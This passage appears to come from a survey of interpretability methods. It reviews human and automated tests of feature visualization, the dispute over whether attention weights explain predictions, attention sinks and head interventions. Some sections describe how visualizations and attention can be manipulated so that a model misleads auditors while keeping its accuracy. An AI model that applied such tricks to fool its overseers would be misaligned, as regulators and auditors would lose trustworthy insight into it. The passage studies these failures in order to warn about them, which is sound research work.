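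Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance once the test became slightly harder. Accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Zimmermann and colleagues checked that activations taper off smoothly, with no separate cluster of extreme images that might follow a different rule. Testing on extreme photographs had therefore made both methods look more useful than they were. The drop in accuracy is the most worrying result, because most of the images a unit responds to are below its top one percent. The units people found easy in the easiest version of the test also weren't reliably the ones they understood in the harder versions.

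A later experiment revealed a flaw in the two-photograph task. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's activation range, which give almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants should have scored 50 percent by chance, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They could still use the remaining reference photographs, which activate the unit least, to reject the test photograph that resembled them.

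The size of this effect depends on the model, so it can reverse a ranking. In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80, but ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26. Small differences between models in that study therefore mean little, though this doesn't show that scale helps. The effect also doesn't explain why photographs beat synthetic images, since Borowski and colleagues found the same lead in trials without weakly activating references.

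### Replacing the participants with a program

Human experiments are expensive. The 2023 team estimated that testing every unit of GoogLeNet alone would cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* and scored more than 70 million units in 835 models.

Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a model trained to rate the similarity of two images as people would. Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating reference images and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones, and let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity of a test image $q$ to a set. For a strongly activating test image $q^+$ and a weakly activating one $q^-$, the estimated probability of a right answer is

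$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)) - (s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-))\,\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the program decides. Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.4 and 0.35. The difference in brackets is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. With $\alpha = 6$, the probability is $\sigma(1.5)$, or about 0.82. If the unit's top photographs have nothing in common, the similarities will be roughly equal and the probability will be near 0.5. The score averages this over 20 trials.

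Zimmermann and colleagues set $\alpha$ using only 5 percent of the units with human scores, then compared the program's scores with the human scores on the full set. The correlation was 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for single units. The highest correlation one could expect for single units is about 0.82, because each human score is based on only about 30 answers. As a stronger test than a correlation with old data, they also predicted in advance which untested units people would find easy or hard. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks and recruited 236 people to judge them. People found the high-scoring units much easier than randomly chosen ones and the low-scoring units much harder.

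GoogLeNet had the highest interpretability score of the 835 models. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of around −0.5, but the model averages all lay between about 0.80 and 0.91. Much of the difference between models came from their share of very hard units. In a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained themselves, the score jumped during the first pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suspect that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replace them with more complex ones.

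A high score means less than the name suggests, because the program predicts how well people do on one particular task, presumably including the gains they make by elimination. Even the untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour, which is easy to match. Such a unit is predictable in a narrow sense, but it doesn't represent anything the network has learned.

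Other automated scores give different results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that its measures of qualities such as clarity correlate above 0.74 with human judgments. But it finds that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks tend to be less interpretable, which is hard to reconcile with GoogLeNet ranking first.

### Sparse autoencoder features and newer pictures

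All the human experiments above tested single neurons or channels, which are often polysemantic. A picture of such a unit may fail because the unit has no single meaning to show, so features from a sparse autoencoder might be a fairer test. In an exploratory comparison using its automated score, the 2024 team found no systematic difference between a layer's original units and the features of two kinds of autoencoder.

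A more recent study casts doubt on whether one automated score could answer this question. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) adapts a method from language models. One language model reads captions of image patches and a feature's activations on them, then writes an explanation. The same model or another uses the explanation to predict the activations on further images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The researchers checked this score in a user study. The score didn't correlate with established measures for autoencoders, such as sparsity, and those measures didn't correlate with one another. A feature dictionary may therefore do well on one measure and poorly on another.

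Colin and colleagues tested people with a task that they could not solve by ruling out a wrong option. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and chose features that mattered for the models' predictions. For each feature, a participant saw a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heat maps of where the feature fired in them. The participant then clicked on the place in a new photograph where the feature should fire. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50, and a click on the strongest spot scored 100. In a separate task, participants described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The 377 people who passed the checks gave about 13,400 responses.

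| Model | Training | Click score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People can locate many of these features well, a more encouraging result than that of the occlusion experiment. But the newer general-purpose models did worse than ViT-B, a model of similar size trained on class labels. The best predictor of a model's score was how tightly its features concentrate on one part of the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) similarly argues that top-activating images explain localized features but may fail for the rest. The correlation between concentration and score could easily be due to chance, though,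 because Colin and colleagues tested many possible predictors on only six models.

The design can't show how much the MACO image contributed, because every participant also saw photographs and heat maps. Fel and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which MACO images beat Fourier images, doesn't settle this either, because photographs had already beaten Fourier images by a wide margin. The tests described earlier, of VITAL and of Zhou and colleagues' diffusion method, don't measure whether viewers can predict a unit's response.

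People's confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. Of the six models, DINOv2 had the features that people were most confident about, but it also had the lowest click score and the least agreement between people's descriptions.

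## Can a feature visualization mislead in principle?

A low score in the human experiments could be due to the participants, the task or the way the images were generated, so a better way of generating them might raise it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether feature visualization can also fail in ways that no viewer could detect. They call a method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on the relevant test images.

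### New pictures, same behaviour

Feature visualizations can mislead in principle. Geirhos and colleagues altered InceptionV1 so that the visualizations of its output units had nothing to do with the classes the units detect. In one version, each unit's visualization showed a class other than its own, and in another, some showed the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With a second method, they made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

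This is possible because optimized images look very different from photographs, and a network's responses to photographs do little to constrain its responses to other inputs. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) reports a similar result, in which the picture for ResNet-50's "wolf spider" unit came to look more like a Dalmatian while the network's accuracy stayed about the same.

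Misleading visualizations are an obvious danger in audits. A company could hide a bias in its model by giving a regulator a network whose feature visualizations look harmless. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a third party who didn't train the model shouldn't rely on feature visualization to inspect it. They concede that most developers don't intend to deceive anyone, and that any particular trick is easy to detect once it is known, though a determined cheat could then switch to another.

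This proves only that a picture can misrepresent a unit's behaviour. A separate test is needed to find out whether this happens in networks that nobody has tampered with.

### Are optimized images processed like photographs?

If the visualization for the class "airplane" contains the features the network uses to recognize airplanes, feeding it back into the network should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of airplanes do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the last layer of an unaltered InceptionV1 because, unlike in the hidden layers, it is known what each unit there is supposed to detect.

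They compared two images by ranking all the activations in a layer for each image and correlating the ranks. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{vis}}$ the average between a class's visualizations and its photographs. The score for a layer is

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}},$$

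which is 1 if a visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. With made-up correlations of 0.40 for the same class, 0.30 for different classes and 0.32 for the visualizations, the score would be 0.02/0.10, or 0.2.

Comparing every pair of photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the study used ten random classes, ten visualizations of each, and a sample of the pairs. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a visualization of a cat is about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza is. The score rose in the last third, but some increase was inevitable because the optimizer had made each image to excite a unit at the end of the network.

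After a reviewer asked whether the optimized images score low simply because they are unfamiliar to the network, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two baselines with photographs from two other collections, one of which shares no classes with ImageNet. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other far more than the visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. So an ordinary change of dataset doesn't explain the low scores, though the optimized images may be much less familiar to the network than either collection.

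The result is solid, but a score of 0 does not necessarily mean "nothing in common". Early layers mostly detect edges and colours, which appear in any photograph, so $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ are probably close together there, and small errors in either can change the score a lot. Geirhos and colleagues smoothed the curve and dropped layers where the gap was under 0.01. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so an image with the right features in odd places would score lower, although photographs of the same class differ in layout too. And if an optimized image does isolate the cause of an activation, as defenders of the method claim, the similarity will be lower by design. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in low-level detail, but argue that the match should at least hold in the layers that respond to parts of objects and more complex concepts.

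The test also covers only the output units of one network. Most of the pictures researchers use show hidden units, such as curve detectors, which have no corresponding class of photographs to compare the pictures against.

Passing the test wouldn't prove much either. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit detects grass, a realistic picture of cows on grass would pass and still mislead viewers into thinking the unit detects cows.

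### Starting from a photograph

One repair is to start the optimization from a photograph instead of noise. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that exaggerates whatever in a given photograph $x_0$ excites the chosen unit, by maximizing

$$f(x) - \lambda\, \lVert h(x) - h(x_0) \rVert,$$

where $f$ is the unit's activation, $h$ is the list of activations in an early layer, and $\lambda$ sets how much the image must keep resembling the photograph inside the network. With $\lambda$ at zero the image drifts towards an ordinary feature visualization, and with a very high $\lambda$ it hardly changes.

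The paper repeats the similarity test with a slightly different correlation, and conventional visualizations again do badly. With a moderate $\lambda$, the accentuated images resemble photographs of their class more closely than those photographs resemble each other. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because each image begins as a photograph and the penalty keeps it close to one in the network's internal representation. The same caution applies to Görgün and colleagues' VITAL, which matches the activations of real photographs in several layers and so optimizes something close to what the test measures.

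Accentuation can also mislead in a new way. When used to accentuate "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, it draws parts of a bus on the iguana, though the network had detected nothing like a bus there. To address this, the paper adds a heat map that hides changes in regions that didn't contribute to the unit's response. In a small human test of unusual cases, people picked the more activating of two images 58.4 percent of the time with accentuated images, 55.9 percent with top photographs and 50.3 percent with no help. The paper reports a significant advantage, which is hard to reconcile with standard errors of about five points on each figure.

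### What the extremes leave open

Feature visualization also has a more basic limit, which comes from maximization itself and remains even with better images. Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function $f$ and give the reader four facts about it: the input where $f$ is lowest, the input where it is highest, and the value at each. The reader then predicts $f(x)$ for new inputs and is judged on the worst prediction. Always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest values takes no skill and is never wrong by more than half the range. Their main theorem is that for most kinds of function, no reader can guarantee a smaller error.

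Two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 are enough to see why:

$$f_1(x) = \begin{cases} 0.1x & x \le 0.5 \\ 1.9x - 0.9 & x > 0.5 \end{cases} \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 1.9x & x \le 0.5 \\ 0.1x + 0.9 & x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

| $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(x)$ | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 1 |
| $f_2(x)$ | 0 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 1 |

Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, with the same values there, so their visualizations are identical. At 0.5 they differ by 0.9. A reader who guesses 0.9 there is off by only 0.05 if the unit is $f_2$ but by 0.85 if it is $f_1$. Whatever the guess, the two errors add up to at least 0.9, so one of them is at least 0.45, and guessing 0.5 is the best anyone can do. (Geirhos and colleagues use a pair with flat stretches where these slope gently, which makes the gap the full range and the guaranteed error exactly half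 of it.)

We can think of $x$ as a dial that gradually turns a blank image into the optimized picture of a dog's face. The unit $f_1$ stays quiet until the face is nearly complete, while $f_2$ fires at a vague resemblance. Nearly all real photographs lie between the ends of the dial, and a reader can't tell from the final picture whether the unit is $f_1$ or $f_2$.

Geirhos and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the reader can't answer even the easier question of whether $f(0.5)$ is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

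### What would a reader have to know already?

A reader who knows something about the function in advance might do better, so Geirhos and colleagues went through a list of assumptions:

| What the reader knows about the function | Can they predict its value? | Can they tell if it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that minimizes average error on some data | No | No |
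| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it only curves upwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no method of reading the picture comes with a guarantee. The pair above accounts for several rows because both functions are piecewise linear and increasing, and a neural network can compute either exactly. Convexity helps a little. It lowers the theorem's guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter, because a convex function can't rise above the straight line between its extremes.

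If the function runs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other and its slope can't exceed $L$, then $f(0.5)$ must lie between $1 - L/2$ and $L/2$. With $L = 1.9$, $f(0.5)$ can be anything from 0.05 to 0.95, the two extremes in the pair above. With $L = 1.2$, it must be between 0.4 and 0.6, and with $L = 1$ only the straight line is possible.

These limits tend to be lower in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which fits the earlier finding that synthetic images were more useful for such a network than for an ordinary one. But Geirhos and colleagues could still replace the visualizations in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 while reducing its accuracy only from 63.9 to 63.8 percent.

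The row for weighted sums looks surprising, since Lucid's method seemed to work perfectly on a weighted sum of two pixels. Take two pixels $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, and the units

$$0.1 + 0.9a - 0.1b \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 + 0.1a - 0.9b.$$

Both units have their lowest activation, 0, when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and their highest, 1, when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. But the first depends mostly on $a$ and the second mostly on $b$, so when both pixels are 1, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. The earlier example limited the length of the whole image, treated as a vector, instead of each pixel, so multiplying the best image by its activation gives back the weights. For this simple kind of unit, then, the choice of constraint decides whether the best image and its activation are enough to determine the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization might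 fix the problem in this case.

### How far the theorem reaches

For almost any unit, then, there could be another with the same visualization and very different behaviour, though training may not produce both. Geirhos and colleagues describe their analysis as worst-case. They point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily learn, but estimating how often it does would require a much better theory of training than anyone has.

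This is also why the theorem doesn't conflict with the experiments in which people used synthetic images and beat chance. People can read many units correctly, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that they will. Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance whether a given unit is one that people read correctly.

The theorem is a weak argument against feature visualization in particular, because the same reasoning would count against almost any testing of a black box. No finite set of examples can determine a function about which the reader assumes nothing, and Geirhos and colleagues note that the theorem also covers a unit's five or ten top photographs. In practice researchers do assume things, for example that a unit responds similarly to similar photographs, so it is more useful to ask whether those assumptions hold for trained networks. The reader in the theorem also can't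 look at the weights, whereas Cammarata and colleagues did so for curve detectors. The similarity test covers less than the theorem but is more damaging, because it found a problem in a network that people study.

Some evidence suggests that a trained network's behavior at its extremes can be a poor guide to its behavior between them. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes making a few small edits to a white image until a model's vector for it is close to its vector for some target, though people see no resemblance. When the image is then blended step by step into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often drops sharply before it recovers. Someone who knew only the two endpoints would have expected it to stay high throughout. These experiments measure a model's whole vector instead of a single unit, so they are only an analogy for feature visualization.

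*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies feature visualization to the image generator Stable Diffusion, gives a different example. A feature can matter more at some of the generator's denoising steps than at others. For one of the four features the paper studies closely, the strongest visualization came from a step where the feature was less often among the most active ones. That picture alone would have given a poor idea of when the model uses the feature.

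The theorem suggests that units whose responses are closer to linear should be easier to interpret from a visualization. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which Zimmermann and colleagues had collected human interpretability scores. Starting from each unit's top photographs, they measured how much the gradient's direction changed between optimization steps. Units with smaller changes at the start were easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure of straightness, taken over the whole optimization path, had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which seems right given that only one of the two measures correlated with the scores.

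Geirhos and colleagues give milder advice than their paper's title suggests. On their conference poster, they recommend feature visualization for exploring and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. The paper adds that anyone proposing a new version of the method should run the similarity test on it, and that users should always look at photographs as well, although someone could manipulate those too.

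*Probing the Probes* (2025) is a reasonable example of this modest use. It studies directions in a vision model that researchers trained to represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse", and optimizes images for them alongside prototypical photographs. The synthetic images were hard to interpret, but they exaggerated features related to the right concept and agreed with the patterns in the photographs. They served as an additional check on a concept the researchers had already chosen. The theorem matters much more when a picture is the only evidence about an unfamiliar unit.

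## Does a high attention weight explain a prediction?

Unlike an optimized image, an attention weight is a number that the model computes and uses, but a high weight does not by itself explain a prediction. A token's contribution to a head's output also depends on the vector that the head copies from it. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the vectors it would copy from them have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1. After weighting, the vectors have lengths of 0.07, 0.4 and 0.1, so the token with the highest weight contributes the shortest vector. A heat map showing high attention to "dull" in a film review is therefore not enough to conclude that a classifier called the review negative because of that word.

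| Token | Weight | Length of vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| dull | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| plot | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The heat map would make "the" the darkest token, although it contributes least. "Dull" supplies about 70 percent of the total.

### Measuring what a head copies

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the contribution instead of the weight. A head's output for token $i$ is a sum with one term for each token $j$ it attends to, and the length of that term is

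$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert.$$

"Attention Is Not Only a Weight" introduces norm-based analysis, which also considers the length, or norm, of the vectors that attention copies. The paper applies this method to BERT on 992 texts from Wikipedia. Earlier research had found that BERT attends heavily to punctuation and to separators, the markers that end each passage. The vectors copied from separators were short, and they tended to be shortest where the weights were highest (rank correlation −0.69), so separators contributed little. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so their weights are not systematically wrong, though the vector lengths still typically varied by about 22 percent around a head's average.

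Rarer words also had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while the attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). BERT seems to discount common words such as "the" mostly through the OV circuit, so a viewer like BertViz, which draws only the weights, can't show this effect.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested weights and contributions on translation, using sentences in which people had marked which German words correspond to which English ones. They trained a transformer to translate and matched each English word to the German word with the highest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with weights and 25.0 percent with contributions, averaged over five training runs. GIZA++, a program built to align words, had an error rate of 21.0 percent. Using contributions gave a moderate improvement, but the choice of layer mattered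 much more. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5 percent with weights and 60.4 percent with contributions.

Norms can mislead too, because they don't measure direction. If a head copies (3, 0) from one token, (−3, 0) from another and (0, 1) from a third, the first two cancel and the smallest contribution is the head's entire output. Later layers may also not use that output. A large contribution therefore shows that the head moved a lot of information, but doesn't by itself explain the prediction.

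### Different weights, same prediction

The best-known dispute about attention concerned simpler models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and gives each word a vector. One attention layer then averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

They first checked whether the attention weights agreed with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with the word. The other was the change in the output when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the agreement with gradients, with a range where the two classes had different values. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately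 before the attention layer.

| Task | Recurrent network | Words processed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Hospital notes, acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put about 68 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words could add noise to such a comparison, but noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was generally higher.

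Jain and Wallace kept each word's vector fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but both gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They concluded that neither heat map could show which word was responsible for the prediction.

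A recurrent network can encode the sentiment of a whole review in each word's vector before the attention layer, so changing the attention weights may barely affect the prediction. Suppose the vectors of three words, taken alone, would give the review scores of −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.011, 0.010 and 0.009. Any weighted average of these scores gives a probability between about 0.009 and 0.011. The diabetes task was different because a few words mark the positive cases, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

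*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of the original words. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. For example, removing the first of the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would leave 0, 0.67 and 0.33. Removing the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of cases, neither removal changed the class predicted by recurrent models that attend to whole sentences.

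In "Is Attention Interpretable?", Serrano and Smith removed attention weights from highest to lowest until the prediction changed, and compared this order with a ranking by gradient. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking changed the prediction with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Both this study and Jain and Wallace's "Attention is not Explanation" found that attention is a better guide to importance when each vector still represents a single word.

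### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had treated attention weights as numbers that could be chosen separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes them from the text using parameters learned with the rest of the model. The average film review in the dataset has 179 words, and with 179 weights to choose for each review, it is easy to find a set that gives the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides one explanation of a prediction, and that the existence of another doesn't make it false.

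Their simplest test replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. On the hockey and baseball posts, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, only from 0.942 to 0.934. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. There is little reason to expect attention to explain predictions that don't need it, and the hockey and baseball task also had the worst agreement in Jain and Wallace's results.

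Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a lot between copies, so the fact that a search could find different weights there means little. Weights for single sentences from film reviews varied much less.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained an adversary, a complete model rewarded for matching the original's predictions while attending differently. It had to use one set of parameters for all texts, which made the task harder than Jain and Wallace's search, but training still produced adversaries. On film reviews, one scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

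They also tested whether the attention weights helped a small network that looks at each word separately classify the texts. The adversaries in this test diverged further from the original than the one just described.

| Task | Equal weights | Small network's own weights | Original model's weights | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
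| Sentences from film reviews | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best or nearly the best guide on every task, which is good evidence that they carry information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both film tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as a point in favour of ordinary attention, but it also supports the other side, because it shows that a model can predict about as well as the original with weights that are useless as a guide to the words. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee meaningful weights.

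A low weight can also mislead. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that models, including BERT, can give almost no weight to words they still rely on.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Much of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Jain and Wallace wanted faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that if a plausible explanation is enough, the existence of alternatives is no objection, and only a study with people could settle whether attention provides a plausible one. They agreed that the adversarial attention weights should make researchers hesitate if the aim is to find the one faithful explanation.

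Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating people's success with a tool as evidence that its explanations are faithful. They imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though none of the heat maps would show how the model reached its prediction. Faithfulness matters most when someone will act on the reasons, such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a heat map that appears to justify it.

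Tests of faithfulness also rely on assumptions. Deleting the important words to see whether the prediction changes assumes that each word contributes independently. If two sentences in a question each make it obvious that the topic is sport, removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so both look unimportant. Serrano and Smith thought this explained part of their result. Jain and Wallace's test assumes that if a model gives the same output, it must have reasoned in the same way, which may not be true.

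Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail some test of this kind, because an explanation always simplifies. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input. The results above fit that approach, because attention was a fairly good guide for patients with diabetes and a poor one for hockey and baseball.

*Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, relays a more basic objection from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should use attention to explain predictions when methods designed to measure importance already exist. The objection seems right for someone who only wants to know which words mattered to a classifier, although the other methods have failures too. It applies less to a researcher who wants to know what a particular head does, because the weights are part of what the head computes. Attention is also still used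 as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that highlights sentences in legal cases, and tests the highlights by removing the top sentences and seeing whether the prediction changes.

### What carries over to transformers

Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter all tested small, mostly recurrent classifiers with one or two attention layers. Their results are not direct evidence about a language model with hundreds of heads.

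The reason for their results does carry over to transformers, which also mix information between tokens, and do so in every layer. Suppose that in layer 1, "good" takes 60 percent of its content from "not" and keeps 40 percent of its own. A head in layer 2 then attends to "good" with a weight of 0.9. If only the weights mattered, 0.54 of what the head receives would come from "not" and 0.36 from "good", but a viewer would colour only "good". This happened in HeadVis, where the odd-one-out head attended to "a" because an earlier head had written Zambian features there.

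A transformer's attention weights are in one respect even weaker evidence than the classifiers' weights. Each weight belongs to one head among many, and its effect must pass through all the later layers, whereas the classifiers' attention layer feeds the final prediction directly.

### Attention sinks

Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. One example is the first token in GPT-2, where Vig and Belinkov found a large amount of null attention.

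The softmax function makes sinks useful, because a head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. If all of a head's scores are 0 at the end of a 100-token text, it gives each token a weight of 0.01 and copies an average of the whole text. If the first token has a score of 7 instead, it gets a weight of 0.92 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.08. The head then outputs almost nothing, as long as the vector copied from the first token is short. The separator tokens in BERT fit this explanation.

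*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why the first token is the natural sink in a model that reads from left to right. Every later token can attend to it, and the rest of the text never changes it because it can attend only to itself. The paper also reports a suggestion by Barbero and colleagues that sinks help the model by absorbing most of the attention. This slows the blending of the tokens' vectors at each attention layer, and too much blending would make them all alike.

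Sinks aren't always at the start. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the sinks in NLLB-200, a translation model, are language tags and punctuation marks. It recommends filtering out these tokens before using the weights for word alignment or visualization. HeadVis ignores only the first position when colouring tokens, so the punctuation would still stand out. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps, the sink moves from step to step and often lands on blank or masked tokens.

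A sink may also hold information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink holds information about the whole input that affects the output. The bright patches in vision transformers turned out to store similar information. A viewer that hides sinks makes the rest of the pattern easier to read, but it could hide something the model uses. Measuring the size of the sink's contribution is a first check, and removing the contribution is a better one.

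### Why did it attend there?

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how researchers since 2019 have increasingly intervened on heads instead of arguing over their weights. In the early work it reviews, Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most made little difference to its performance. Setting a head's output to zero can give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so some researchers replace it with the head's average output. With either method, backup heads can hide the effect of the intervention.

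Ablation shows whether a head matters, but not why it attended to one token rather than another. Kamath and colleagues had this problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Their earlier attribution graph correctly showed that the model had attended to "Sally" and copied it, but did not explain the interesting part, which is how the model picked out that token.

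Splitting the attention scores into pairs of features showed that the relevant heads attended to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the heads' QK circuits read them. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate.

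Another of their examples shows that an attention weight can be hard to interpret without knowing which head it belongs to. Asked to answer yes or no, Haiku says "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they don't. A display that summed the attention of all these heads could show the colour attending to "banana" in both prompts, even though the answers are opposite.

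In the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues changed the input these heads receive from the colour word, strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one. The heads that detect a match attended less to "banana", the heads that detect a mismatch attended more, and the answer changed to "No". An explanation of the attention predicted how both the weights and the output would change, which is a stricter test than any in the 2019 dispute.

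The explanation still stops at the features. For the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how Haiku identified the correct option, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens.

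## Do the top examples shown for a neuron or feature represent it?

A person or a language model gives a feature a name, such as "name of an aunt or uncle", after reading a page of texts on which the feature was active. The name can therefore only be as good as the selection of texts.

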